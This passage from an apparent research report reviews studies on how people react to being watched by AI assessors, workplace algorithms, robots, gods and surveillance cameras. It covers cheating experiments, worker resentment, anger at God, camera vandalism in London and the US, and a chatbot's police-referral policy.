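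In an exploratory analysis, people who expected an AI assessor said they gave less weight to ethical and social considerations than those who expected a human. By contrast, people tend to think that even minor local spirits care about morality. People apparently do not assume that an AI assessor is looking for goodness, so its makers would probably have to tell them that it is.

In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, de Bellis says that people become what they believe AI wants to see: "analytical, rule-compliant, predictable". The studies best support "analytical". They measured how people described themselves, and an applicant can easily claim to be logical or kind without acting that way. If an AI announced that it valued kindness, people would describe themselves as kinder but might not act more kindly.

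### Why mystery might help a god and hurt a machine

Believers do not know when or how their god will punish someone. In the coin games, those who thought of their god as watchful and punishing still treated strangers slightly more fairly, whereas students who did not know how a machine would check them told bigger lies. No experiment has compared uncertainty about a god's punishment with uncertainty about a machine's checks, so the following explanations are conjecture.

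One possible explanation is that religious believers and the Paderborn students were uncertain about different things. People who believe in an all-knowing god are sure that it saw what they did, and are uncertain only about the punishment. The students did not know how likely anyone was to look at the card, so they may have hoped to avoid being caught. Believers don't have that hope, and not knowing the punishment may make them fear the worst.

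People may also imagine different things when they don't know how a person will judge them or how a program works. They can easily imagine that the person disapproves, whereas they may imagine that the program has a rule they could slip past, but not that it feels contempt for a liar. This would fit the smaller lies students told to a human whose rules they didn't know. A god would have the same effect as the human, because believers think it has a mind.

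People may also stop finding a machine mysterious as soon as they deal with it. In *Cheating with robots* (2019), Petisca, Esteves and Paiva had 72 people in Portugal play a similar die game. Some played beside a robotic head that stared at them in silence, and nobody explained why it was there. Others played beside the same head while it gave scripted instructions, and the rest played alone. Players claimed to have guessed right 53 percent of the time beside the silent robot, which was not clearly more than chance, compared with 58 percent beside the talking one and 59 percent alone.

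In their later paper, the researchers suggest that people behaved honestly while they did not know what the robot could do, and felt free to cheat once its scripted speech exposed its limits. On this view, uncertainty about a machine's abilities can make it better at deterring cheating, as long as people imagine it has powers they have not seen. A god avoids this kind of exposure because it never has to recite a script to the people it watches.

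This experiment supports the idea only weakly. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, and people felt about equally watched by both robots. The die was also fixed so that the bottom showed the higher number in 12 of the 20 throws. An honest player who always guessed "bottom" would be right 60 percent of the time, slightly more often than the average player in any group.

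A better test would tell one group that a machine checks every report but not what the penalty is, and tell another group the penalty but not how often the machine checks. If the conjecture about certainty is right, the first group should lie less than the second. Repeating the experiment with human checkers would show whether people respond to the secrecy itself or to the kind of mind they imagine is checking.

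### Reporting the cash in a found wallet

Suppose an AI asks everyone who hands in a wallet how much cash was inside, and sometimes checks with the owner. If it publishes how often it checks and what the penalty is, people will probably be about as honest with it as with a human clerk who follows the same rules. This prediction is weak because it rests on one experiment, which could have missed a fairly large difference.

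If the AI keeps its rules secret, about as many people may lie to it as would lie to a clerk with secret rules, but more of the liars would say that the wallet was empty instead of pocketing one note. This prediction is also weak, because the large difference in Paderborn came from a few dozen students and a simple computer program. The study needs repeating with a system that people regard as intelligent.

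An AI that showed it had noticed something, perhaps by telling the finder that the owner remembered having €90, should get more honest answers than one that silently recorded the answer. The results with the robot that commented on suspicious luck support this prediction somewhat better, at least for a single half-hour encounter. Workers who hear such comments every day often resist them.

All three predictions assume that people think the AI might not know the answer. Someone who believed it had already counted the notes would have no reason to lie about them, and would have to decide whether to take the money openly.

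## Workers monitored by algorithms

Research on monitored work is more informative about resentment and defiance than a short laboratory game, such as the half-hour session in which people rolled dice beside a talking robot. Employees whose company installs monitoring software work under it day after day, usually without having agreed to it, so they have time to get angry and find ways around it.

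*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in the United States, with 1,195 people in total, that tested whether people react worse to monitoring by an algorithm than to the same monitoring by a person. Three of the experiments measured perceived autonomy, the feeling of being free to choose how to behave.

### Three experiments with an AI monitor

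In the first experiment, 107 people wrote about a time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy under the AI (2.81 on a 7-point scale) than under the person (3.32; *d* = 0.32). They also remembered a stronger wish to resist the AI (3.54) than the person (2.93; *d* = 0.31). Resistance covered criticizing the monitoring, avoiding it, trying to game it and looking for another organisation. Both resistance averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical participant did not particularly want to resist either. People also chose their own memories, so the two situations they compared may have differed in more than whether an AI or a person was monitoring them.

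The second experiment removed that problem by monitoring 157 students on Zoom. Small groups brainstormed themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was a Zoom account that the researchers had created. After three minutes, each group's monitor told the students that they were not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

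Students monitored by the AI listed 6.07 attractions on average, compared with 8.37 for students monitored by the research assistant (*d* = 0.52). When the researchers invited feedback on the study, 30.9 percent of the AI group criticized the surveillance, compared with 6.6 percent of the research assistant's group. One student objected that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The AI complained after three minutes however well a group was doing, so the objection was fair. The research assistant's complaint was just as arbitrary, but few students held it against the assistant.

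The AI feed stayed in the meeting throughout and sent its message in writing, while the assistant left, came back and spoke. In the third experiment, with 117 people, Schlund and Zitek made the two monitors nearly identical. Both appeared as a name without video, both stayed for the whole task, and both sent written messages. The differences shrank but did not disappear:

- Perceived autonomy averaged 3.91 under the AI and 4.61 under the person (*d* = 0.70).
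- Seven of the 60 people under the AI criticized the surveillance, and none of the 57 under the person did.
- People under the AI listed 6.18 attractions, and people under the person listed 7.74 (*d* = 0.43).

Neither Zoom experiment had a group that worked unwatched, so the AI may have discouraged people or the human monitor may have motivated them. The shorter lists also may not have been a form of defiance. Schlund and Zitek had expected people to hold back ideas because they felt less free, but in the third experiment perceived autonomy predicted who complained, not how many ideas people listed. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may have found the AI unsettling or had trouble concentrating. If so, the AI made people resentful and less productive, but they were not deliberately disobeying it.

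### Why an algorithm might feel more confining

Schlund and Zitek's explanation starts from many people's assumption that software counts behavior without understanding the circumstances. A student who looks away from the screen during an online exam may be thinking, but the software might flag it as cheating. People who expect this kind of mistake avoid even innocent behavior that the software might misread. One student whose exams were monitored by software said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now."

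People make the opposite mistake with a human monitor. They tend to overestimate how well others can read their intentions, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. So they feel freer to look out of the window, because they trust a person to see that they are only thinking.

The last part of the explanation is reactance, the urge to resist a loss of freedom. Sharon and Jack Brehm set out the theory in a 1981 book. It comes down to four steps:

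1. A person believes they are free to do something.
2. Someone or something threatens that freedom or removes it.
3. The person feels an unpleasant urge to get the freedom back, which is stronger the more the freedom matters to them.
4. They do what is forbidden, refuse to do what is demanded, or criticize whatever they blame for the loss.

Reactance can affect people who had no wish to misbehave. If someone picks up a lost wallet intending to return it, and an AI then tells them to, returning it looks like obedience. They will probably still return it, since keeping it would be wrong and could get them into trouble, but they may complain bitterly about the AI. Criticism is the easiest way to restore a sense of freedom, and it may be the only safe way if the AI punishes disobedience. Reactance therefore predicts more resentment than open defiance under a watcher that can punish.

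The first step may also differ between gods and machines. Someone who grew up believing that God sees everything never had the freedom to act unseen, so God's watching takes nothing away from them. An AI introduced partway through people's lives would take away privacy they were used to. If so, the first generation to live with a watchful AI should resent it most, and people born later might hardly notice it. None of the monitoring studies tested this, because all of them involved people who knew what it was like to work unwatched.

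### People who preferred the algorithm

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in five experiments with 3,499 people. They reasoned that people dislike tracking mainly because somebody might think badly of them, and that nobody will if only an algorithm sees the data.

In their first experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a practice test later that week. One used only an algorithm, and the other also involved a human analyst. About 79 percent chose the algorithm alone. In the second, 215 business students compared two job offers that differed only in who would analyse data from a badge recording their social interactions at work. They were more likely to accept the job with the algorithm, rating it 3.54 out of 7, compared with 2.66 for the other. They expected to worry less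 about being judged in that job, and they expected more autonomy, the reverse of what Schlund and Zitek found.

The preference persisted across several changes to the scenario. In the fifth experiment, 1,003 people imagined that their employer offered them a smartwatch that tracked their work or their health. They were more willing to accept it when an algorithm analysed the data (3.81 compared with 3.30), whether it tracked work or health. They also expected the algorithm's feedback to be more trustworthy.

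People can prefer an algorithm to a human analyst without liking it. In the smartwatch experiment, people who imagined the algorithm still scored 5.27 out of 7 for feeling judged and evaluated, not far below the 5.81 for human tracking. In another experiment, being monitored at all mattered far more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. Of the people who imagined a job without monitoring, 82 percent liked their situation, compared with 47 percent of those who imagined being tracked by an algorithm and about 41 percent of those who imagined being tracked by a person.

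If people tolerate an algorithm because it doesn't judge them, as this research suggests, they may also find it easier to cheat. The students in Zurich did when they reported their coin tosses to a machine.

### Monitoring to help and monitoring to evaluate

Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results. They asked 814 people to imagine selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, either to evaluate the workers' performance or to give them feedback to help them develop. The table gives the average answers on 7-point scales.

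| Purpose of the monitoring | Perceived autonomy: algorithm | Perceived autonomy: person | Intention to quit: algorithm | Intention to quit: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To evaluate the worker | 2.49 | 2.85 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker develop | 3.18 | 3.03 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the company wanted to evaluate them, people felt less free under the algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). When the company wanted to help them, people felt slightly freer and were slightly less inclined to quit under the algorithm, though these differences could be due to chance. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to help lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, compared with only 0.28 points for replacing the evaluating algorithm with a person.

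Schlund and Zitek suggest that people can put an algorithm's mistakes in context when the feedback is only for them. If a smartwatch misses a bicycle ride, the error is a minor nuisance to someone who wants to get fit, but someone who needs the recorded exercise for an insurance discount loses money. A human coach might think less of the person even when nothing depends on the result.

Purpose is a sensible explanation, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. Raveendhran and Fast varied the purpose of tracking too, in their third experiment, with 1,101 employed adults. People accepted tracking more readily when the company promised to use the data only for their personal development. But they still preferred the algorithm, by 2.91 to 2.59, when the company said it would use the data for personnel decisions.

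The algorithms also had different roles, which may matter as much. In Raveendhran and Fast's studies, companies used an algorithm to analyse the data but made the decisions themselves, whereas Schlund and Zitek's algorithm seemed to assess the worker. People may accept a machine that measures them but object to one that judges them. Raveendhran and Fast think that employees who accept automated tracking could still dislike software that makes personnel decisions on its own. Their human option also usually added an analyst to a tracking device, so people were choosing between one watcher and two, whereas in the Zoom experiments the person replaced the machine.

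A watchful, benevolent AI would both measure people and judge them, which puts it closer to the algorithm that evaluated sales calls. Its makers could present it as a moral coach, which would be benevolent in the sense of caring rather than forgiving. The call-centre results suggest that people would resent a coach less. But the participants only imagined the job for a few minutes, and nobody fined them. People who were coached and then fined would presumably remember the fine more than the coaching. Schlund and Zitek doubt that anyone could present software for detecting unethical behavior as a form of personal development, and they warn of a backlash if monitoring presented as help turns out to be evaluation.

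### What happens in real jobs

People imagining a job don't experience the months of daily monitoring that could wear them down or make them stop noticing it. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 samples, many of them from real workplaces, to find out how electronic monitoring of any kind, from call recording to tracking software, is related to how people feel and work.

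Monitoring had no apparent relationship with performance (average correlation −0.01, confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03). An earlier meta-analysis by Backhaus had found a positive relationship, and Siegel and colleagues had predicted one too. Monitored people were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). They also reported slightly more counterproductive behavior (0.09), which includes loafing, wasting resources and mistreating colleagues.

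These correlations are small, and one of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1 percent of the differences between people. The link with counterproductive behavior rests on only 11 samples. Nearly all come from outside the laboratory, so employers may have installed monitoring where staff already misbehaved. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so few involved anything people would now call AI.

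The link between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, so an experiment that lasts an hour may underestimate how much people will come to dislike a watcher. The link was also stronger when the monitoring system gave people feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02), and job satisfaction fell further. Comments like the robot's remarks about suspicious luck may therefore reduce cheating in a single session but become hard to live with. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to test whether presenting monitoring as help reduces stress or dissatisfaction, so the evidence for that idea still comes mostly from studies of imagined jobs.

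Surveys of people who work under algorithms are closer to the AI case. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance trusted the platform's system less, thought it less fair and worried more about privacy. These attitudes were related to whether workers intended to comply, change their behavior or resist.

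The loss of trust and fairness was worse among workers who thought the system took their behavior out of context, as Schlund and Zitek's explanation would predict. But these workers were less concerned about privacy, perhaps because software that sees only fragments of a person seems to know less about them. These are correlations between workers' own answers, and workers reported whether they intended to resist, not whether they did. Still, the results suggest that taking more context into account would reduce complaints about trust and fairness but increase those about privacy.

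### Feeling distrusted and feeling less responsible

Monitoring could increase misconduct by changing how responsible people feel for it. In a survey of more than 100 employees, described by Thiel and colleagues in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), those who were monitored reported breaking more rules. In their experiment with 200 people, participants told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task than those who weren't told this.

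Thiel and colleagues suggest that monitored employees break more rules because they feel less responsible for their own conduct. If the software is there to stop wrongdoing, employees no longer see stopping it as their job, and their own moral standards influence them less. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* reports that people who felt their employer treated them fairly were less likely to lose this sense of responsibility.

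*Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) suggests that monitoring may also make people steal more. Only the experiment on cheating supports a causal claim. The findings on theft and slow working came from the survey, and a suspicious employer with resentful staff could produce the same pattern.

Other experiments point to distrust as the cause. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021) found that an ethics code reduced misconduct, unlike the Ten Commandments reminder tested in 25 laboratories. But also telling workers that they were being monitored largely cancelled the benefit, apparently because they felt less trusted. In the field experiment *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, monitoring improved the quality of people's work only when the incentives were harsh, and it made them substantially less punctual whatever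 the incentives. It had no effect on theft, and 10 percent of workers stole something. The researchers think workers were retaliating for the distrust.

If an AI guardian has the same effect, people will obey it where it punishes them and become less considerate elsewhere. For example, someone may return a lost wallet to avoid a fine but not bother to hold a door. This prediction has weak to moderate support. Several teams found that monitoring undermines good conduct, but the robot experiments found less cheating under observation, and nobody has worked out which conditions produce which result. If people believed the AI was all-seeing, they would have fewer places to retaliate. They also couldn't get away from it, whereas an unhappy employee can quit, so some might attack the equipment, as people already do with public cameras.

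Believers in a watchful god could lose their sense of responsibility too. The students in Johnson's study who saw God as authoritarian felt less responsible for helping, but in the coin games, people who believed in a watchful, punishing god played slightly more fairly. Perhaps believers feel that a god's demands are their own values, while workers rarely feel that way about an employer's rules. Thiel and colleagues' finding about fairness suggests that an AI might avoid some of the damage if people thought its rules were just.

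### A watcher that understands

The fear of being judged out of context shouldn't apply to a god who knows people's thoughts. If a camera records someone picking up a wallet and putting it in a bag, the finder may worry that it looks like theft. A believer doesn't worry that God will misread the act, because God knows they are taking the wallet to the police. On Schlund and Zitek's account, that believer should feel freer when watched by God than when watched by the camera.

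No study has asked believers about this. Being understood also has a drawback, because the same god knows about any temptation to keep the cash. If Raveendhran and Fast are right that people mainly dislike the thought of someone judging them, they should find a god's watching more oppressive than any software's. The illusion of transparency doesn't settle this, because people who overestimate what a supervisor knows about their intentions still don't think the supervisor knows everything.

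Workers do seem to want their watchers to notice them as people. In *Watched but Not Seen*, Jansen, Noorda and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 3,089 Dutch employees. Those whose employers used devices to monitor more aspects of their work were more likely to feel that their supervisor ignored their interests and opinions, or that they did not belong in the organisation. Monitoring by supervisors, colleagues or customers showed no clear link with these feelings. Devices had a small effect, about 0.05 points on a 5-point scale for each of up to four monitored aspects. The estimate for supervisors was only slightly lower, so the difference between devices and people could be due to chance.

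An AI that understood people might avoid this complaint. Schlund and Zitek collected their data before ChatGPT was released, and their "AI Technology Feed" could only send a fixed message. People used to explaining their problems to a chatbot may not assume that an AI ignores context. The AI would not even need to understand them well, since many participants in the sham-prediction experiment were convinced that an AI knew how they would invest.

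But an AI that seems to understand will probably also seem to judge. Raveendhran and Fast warn that humanlike features, which usually make people like a technology more, could put them off when it is tracking them. The crowdworkers' answers suggest that people would also have less privacy. So an understanding AI should make people less angry about unfair verdicts but angrier about intrusion, and they might comply slightly more because they would care what it thought of them. This is a guess based on separate studies, and it is uncertain whether resentment would rise or fall overall.

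A new version of the Zoom experiment could easily test part of this. One group would receive the original message that they were not producing enough ideas. A second would work under a chatbot that first asked what they were trying to do and took the answer into account. A third would work unwatched. Comparing the last two groups would show whether such a chatbot is better than no AI.

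## Anger at God, damaged cameras and chatbots that report their users

Many people who believe that God sees everything get angry at God, though they can't complain to a manager or look for another job as monitored workers can. The experiments on giving and cheating did not measure this anger, so readers may wrongly conclude from them that believers never resent the god who watches them.

### What makes believers angry

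Much of the research on anger toward God comes from Julie Exline, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. According to Mockingbird's *Glad, Sad, Bad, and Mad*, between one-third and two-thirds of American adults say they sometimes feel angry at God. When researchers asked the same people to think about a specific event involving suffering, about half reported anger or other negative feelings toward God because of it. Live Science reports that as many as 87 percent of a sample of college students had felt angry at God after personal setbacks. These figures vary too much to give a single rate, but the feeling is common.

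Exline and her colleagues found that anger at God often follows deaths, illnesses, accidents and natural disasters, but can also follow a personal failure or a hurt caused by another person (Medical Xpress, 2011). People become angry when they hold God responsible for what happened and see God's intentions as cruel or uncaring. Some think God has abandoned or betrayed them.

Exline told the Ohio public radio station WKSU that in many of her studies, the people angriest at God had not gone through terrible tragedies. How people interpret God's part in an event may therefore matter more than how badly it hurt them.

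In interviews for *Lived experiences of young adults facing a recent diagnosis of cancer*, two participants reacted in ways that fit Exline's account, though two people are too few to establish a rule. One took the illness as a punishment, cried over past sins and felt guilty. The other, who had always tried to help people, asked God, "Don't you have the power?" Both thought God could have kept them healthy, but only the one who felt innocent was angry.

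Anger at God tends to go with distress. Exline lists anxiety, depression and lower life satisfaction as possible consequences of repressing this anger. *Religiosity, Emotions and Health* found that cancer patients who mistrusted God tended to have more negative emotions. These are correlations, and people who are already depressed may be quicker to think God has treated them badly.

Exline does not describe being watched as a cause of anger at God. People are angry because they think God hurt them or failed to help, and those who feel abandoned complain of too little attention. In this they differ from the monitored workers, but the evidence for the difference has two gaps. The researchers asked about suffering, so participants had little reason to mention surveillance. People who hated the idea of a God who sees everything may also have stopped believing, and a survey about relationships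 with God would then miss much of their resentment.

Some believers seem to want privacy from God. An article from Biola University, a Christian university in California, notes the irony that people try to hide their anger from a God they think knows everything. These believers may feel less closely watched in daily life than their beliefs imply.

### Complaining without leaving

Exline and her colleagues also asked which kinds of protest people consider morally acceptable. They surveyed 358 undergraduates and 471 other adults about questioning God, complaining to God, getting angry at God, and turning away from God, which could mean becoming an atheist.

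Case Western Reserve University's *Dare you protest against God?* reports that being assertive with God could strengthen people's faith and how close they feel to God. According to Biola University's article, people with the strongest relationships with God tend to think it is acceptable to complain and ask hard questions, but wrong to walk away or rebel. Exline compares this to a marriage that has room for some griping. She says Judaism treats occasional anger as a natural part of a relationship with God, whereas devout Christians may feel guilty or afraid when they are angry.

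The surveys do not establish that complaining brings people closer to God, because people who are secure in their faith may feel freer to complain. But if tolerating complaints does help, an AI overseer should let people argue with its decisions.

Loyalty makes believers reluctant to leave their religion, but few people would feel that they had betrayed an AI by rejecting it. Rejecting an AI would also achieve less, because people who stop believing in God no longer feel watched by him, whereas drivers who reject traffic cameras still get fined. People who cannot escape a machine by rejecting it may try to disable it.

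### London's emission-zone cameras

Drivers must pay £12.50 for each day they drive an older, more polluting vehicle in London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, or ULEZ. Cameras read number plates, and drivers who fail to pay the charge can receive a penalty notice. In August 2023 the city extended the zone to cover nearly all of Greater London.

Opponents attacked many of the cameras. Police counted 767 damaged and 220 stolen between April and the end of October, according to ITV's *Nearly 1,000 Ulez cameras damaged or stolen in seven months* (2023). City AM's *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion despite 300 incidents* reports that 2,750 cameras were planned for the new areas. The 987 damaged or stolen cameras would equal 36 percent of that number, but people may have attacked some cameras more than once, and some may have been in the older part of the zone. Most of the damage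 was in outer London, where the charge was new, according to BBC's *Ulez*.

The attackers ran little risk at the time. Police had arrested five people by the end of October, about one for every 200 cameras. A few later received heavy punishments. The Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026) reports the sentence of a 63-year-old man who blew up a camera in December 2023 because he opposed the scheme. Staff who worked on the scheme also faced threats and abuse, according to Transport for London, whose account appears in a notice from Britain's information regulator, the ICO. Transport for London blames the opposition on a "vociferous minority", though it has an interest in making its critics sound few.

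Compliance rose over roughly the same period, despite one of the largest campaigns of camera damage anywhere. According to the Mayor of London, the share of vehicles seen driving in London that met the emission standards went from 91.6 percent in June 2023 to 96.7 percent after the first year of the larger zone. The share that failed therefore fell by about 60 percent, from 8.4 to 3.3 percent. In February 2017, when the first changes connected with the scheme began, only 39 percent of vehicles had met the standards.

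Cameras were only part of the reason. The Mayor of London also credits a £210 million scrappage scheme that helped people get rid of more than 53,000 older vehicles. Many drivers would have replaced an ageing car anyway, and others may have stopped driving into London, which would also raise the percentage. The figures don't measure how many drivers were angry at the mayor but bought a cleaner car.

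The London attacks are also weak evidence that people resent being watched. The man who blew up a camera opposed the scheme it enforced, and many drivers would presumably have been just as angry if human inspectors had collected the charge. London is better evidence that when a machine enforces a rule people reject, most comply and a small number attack the machine.

### Plate readers in the United States

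Flock Safety's cameras are closer to a test of whether people resent being watched, because they mainly record passing cars for police to search, rather than collect a fee from drivers. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use the company's technology. It also cites the advocacy group DeFlock's count of more than 130,000 AI-powered plate readers on American streets, made by Flock and other companies.

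NPR reviewed local news reports and found vandalism of Flock cameras in at least 36 states. *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that people were cutting cameras down almost daily, but calls the damage a drop in the ocean. Destroying one camera a day for a year would remove less than 0.3 percent of 130,000 cameras. That is far below the rate in London, even allowing for attacks that never made the news.

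Much of the defiance has been legal. Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, regularly stands on a street corner and blocks a Flock camera's view with a sign on a long pole. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he told NPR. DeFlock The USA's *When Voters Get a Say, Surveillance Tech Loses* (2026) reports that voters have opposed plate readers in local ballots, though the publisher is a campaign site with a stake in the outcome.

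Protest against these cameras has also had results. Whittaker reports that the Los Angeles police let their contract with Flock expire, citing serious concerns about privacy and civil liberties, and that other departments took the vandalism as a sign that residents wanted the cameras gone. A grand jury declined to charge someone accused of destroying a camera. People who damage cameras may therefore have their neighbours' approval, which makes the law a weaker deterrent.

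Polls suggest that roughly half of Americans oppose the cameras:

- A YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46 percent opposed, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026). Whittaker notes that a majority had supported the technology a year earlier.
- Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) found that opponents of police use outnumbered supporters by 23 percentage points among registered voters, with 17 percent unsure. That implies about 53 percent against and 30 percent in favour.
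- Police1's *Survey* (2026) reports 54 percent opposed. Yet nearly 60 percent wanted to keep programs that already existed, and many said that more safeguards would increase their support.

The apparent contradiction in the last result may arise because people dislike plate readers in general but think their own police use them well, or because they have got used to the cameras nearby. Either way, opposition in a poll does not mean that people will demand that an existing watcher be removed.

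Navigator Research also asked people to choose their three main concerns from a list of eight. A third chose the collection of information about people not suspected of a crime, a third chose collection without consent, and 32 percent chose the government's ability to track people's daily movements. Fewer than a quarter chose the risk of someone using the data for stalking, although news stories had described police officers doing that. These answers suggest that many people object to mass surveillance even when nobody abuses it.

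Later in the same poll, 55 percent agreed that fighting crime should not require "putting everyone under constant surveillance". This result is less informative because describing surveillance so unfavorably probably raised the figure.

Abuse and error have also fed the backlash. NPR reports that a sheriff's office in Texas used the system to track a woman who may have had an abortion. It also cites a California police department's analysis in which Flock had misread the plate in 71 percent of its alerts. Supporters answer that the cameras help find stolen vehicles and missing people, and a preliminary study suggests that they deter car theft. In August 2026 Flock shortened how long it recommends storing data and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system. It is too early to know whether these changes have made people less angry.

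### A chatbot that can alert the police

A chatbot is a little more like a god who perceives thoughts than a road camera is, because the camera records where people go, while the chatbot receives the thoughts they choose to type. Until a company explains what it does with conversations, users may also assume that nobody else will read them.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that the company's systems send the conversations of ChatGPT users who are planning to harm others to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

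OpenAI's (2025) policy on requests from the authorities, issued in December, allows the company to disclose a user's data in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "to a person". That wording seems broad enough to include danger to the user, although answering a police request is different from contacting the police unprompted.

By April 2026 OpenAI's language on referrals was firmer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that if a user's chats point to a credible and immediate danger to other people, "we notify law enforcement". The criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Software flags suspicious activity, and trained staff then review the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI may also warn parents who have linked their account to a teenager's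 if the teenager seems to be in acute distress.

The shift from "may refer" to "notify" could reflect a change in practice or only in wording. Neither statement gives the number of people OpenAI has reported or describes how users reacted. Nobody appears to have published a survey or usage data that isolate the policy's effect. Total usage would be a poor measure because people could keep asking ChatGPT for recipes but stop telling it about their worst thoughts.

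The experiments on monitored work suggest that people could react to human review in two opposite ways. It should reassure those who fear that software will take their words out of context, as Schlund and Zitek's participants seemed to. But Raveendhran and Fast found that people accept tracking more readily when no human sees the data. A novelist who asks ChatGPT about poisons might be relieved that a person checks before anyone calls the police, but also mortified that a stranger has read the rest of the conversation. An experiment could show half its participants the referral policy and then ask everyone which topics they would discuss with a chatbot.

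### Whom people can blame

People who are angry at a camera or a chatbot can blame whoever runs it. O'Rourke objects to paying taxes for the camera, and drivers in London can vote against the mayor. Believers may be furious with a priest or a church, but they do not think the church installed God or could remove God.

Anger at an operator also divides people by party. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that President Trump said he likes the cameras. In Navigator Research's poll, "MAGA Republicans", Trump's core supporters, were the only partisan group in which more people supported the cameras (46 percent) than opposed them (40 percent). Many people might judge a watchful AI by whether they support the government or company behind it.

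A benevolent AI would avoid some of these complaints. It would not stalk a former partner, and it might rarely misread a plate. But if it watched everyone, it would still raise the three most common concerns in Navigator Research's poll, because it would collect information about innocent people, without their consent, wherever they went. People might mind this less if they trusted the AI, but the poll asked about police cameras, so it cannot show how much less.

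A watchful AI's benevolence could also lead people to blame it for harm it fails to prevent, as believers blame God for suffering they think God could have prevented and ought to have wanted to prevent. Few people blame a traffic camera for a crash, because nobody expects it to care or thinks it could have stopped the cars. If someone loses a wallet with the rent money in it, and the AI knows where it is and says nothing, they may end up angrier at the AI than at the person who kept the wallet.

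An AI could publicly answer such complaints, which God seldom does. It could explain, for example, that it stayed silent to protect the finder's privacy. But the explanation would also confirm that the AI knew and chose not to act. People could also reject the stated reason, whereas believers can tell themselves that God has a reason beyond human understanding.

### Resentment and defiance

If a government or company imposed a watchful AI on a country like the United States, a large minority and perhaps a majority of people would probably resent it from the start, even if it fined nobody. The polls on plate readers moderately support this prediction for a system that people associate with the police, but only weakly for an AI that people sincerely believe is benevolent, since no pollster has asked about one.

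Later, people would also resent the AI for harm that it failed to prevent. The more power and goodwill they credited it with, the stronger their resentment should be. This prediction has weak support because it assumes that people would hold a machine to the standard they apply to God. Some would probably blame its owners instead. But anger at God is so common that a reputation for benevolence seems unlikely to protect an AI from anger.

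Open defiance should be much rarer than resentment. In London and the United States, few people attacked cameras, while many more complained, campaigned or did nothing. London provides moderate support for the prediction that most people would comply with a rule they disliked, because compliance rose there during the attacks, though subsidies and fines contributed. Sabotage would probably be most common where the system was new, as it was in outer London.

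An AI that saw nearly everything would also see who damaged it. Most of the people who attacked cameras in London avoided arrest, at least at first, and fewer would attack the AI if they expected it to identify them. Resentful people might then object openly, such as by voting, suing or standing on a corner with a sign. If the AI punished that too, they would have no safe way to object, and these cases don't show what people would do then.

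## Trust among people who believe they are watched

Someone who resents a watcher may still be glad that it watches everybody else. A woman who has lost her wallet probably hopes that whoever finds it fears a camera, a god or an AI, even if she would rather nobody watched her. People's trust in a watcher can therefore differ from their trust in the other people it watches. They might distrust their city's AI and still deal with strangers more easily because of it, or admire the AI and have no idea which of their neighbours are honest.

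### Five dollars, tripled

The best evidence on trust between people comes from *In Their God We Trust* (Pasek, Vishkin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three preregistered experiments with 1,784 people from six groups: Christians and Muslims in the United States, religious Jews and Muslim Palestinian citizens in Israel, and indigenous Christians and Hindus of Indian descent in Fiji. The Israeli experiment took place shortly after deadly violence between the two communities in May 2021.

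In the American version of the trust game, player A starts with $5, and the researchers triple whatever A sends to player B. If A sends $3, B receives $9. A ends with $6.50 if B returns $4.50, but with only $2 if B returns nothing. A gains by sending money only if B returns more than a third of what B received, so the share B returns shows whether B deserved A's trust.

Everyone played four rounds, twice as B and then twice as A, with different strangers whose religion they knew. In the second round as B, the researchers asked players to think about God and how God would want them to behave. In the second round as A, players learned that their partner had been asked to think about God. The table gives the averages.

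| Country | Share A sent: ordinary round | Share A sent: partner asked to think about God | Share B returned: ordinary round | Share B returned: asked to think about God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 66% | 47% | 60% |
| Israel | 50% | 57% | 41% | 46% |
| Fiji | 50% | 53% | 45% | 49% |

People trusted a partner more when they knew the partner would be thinking about God, and those partners did return more. In the United States and Fiji, both effects were about as large when the two people had different religions as when they shared one.

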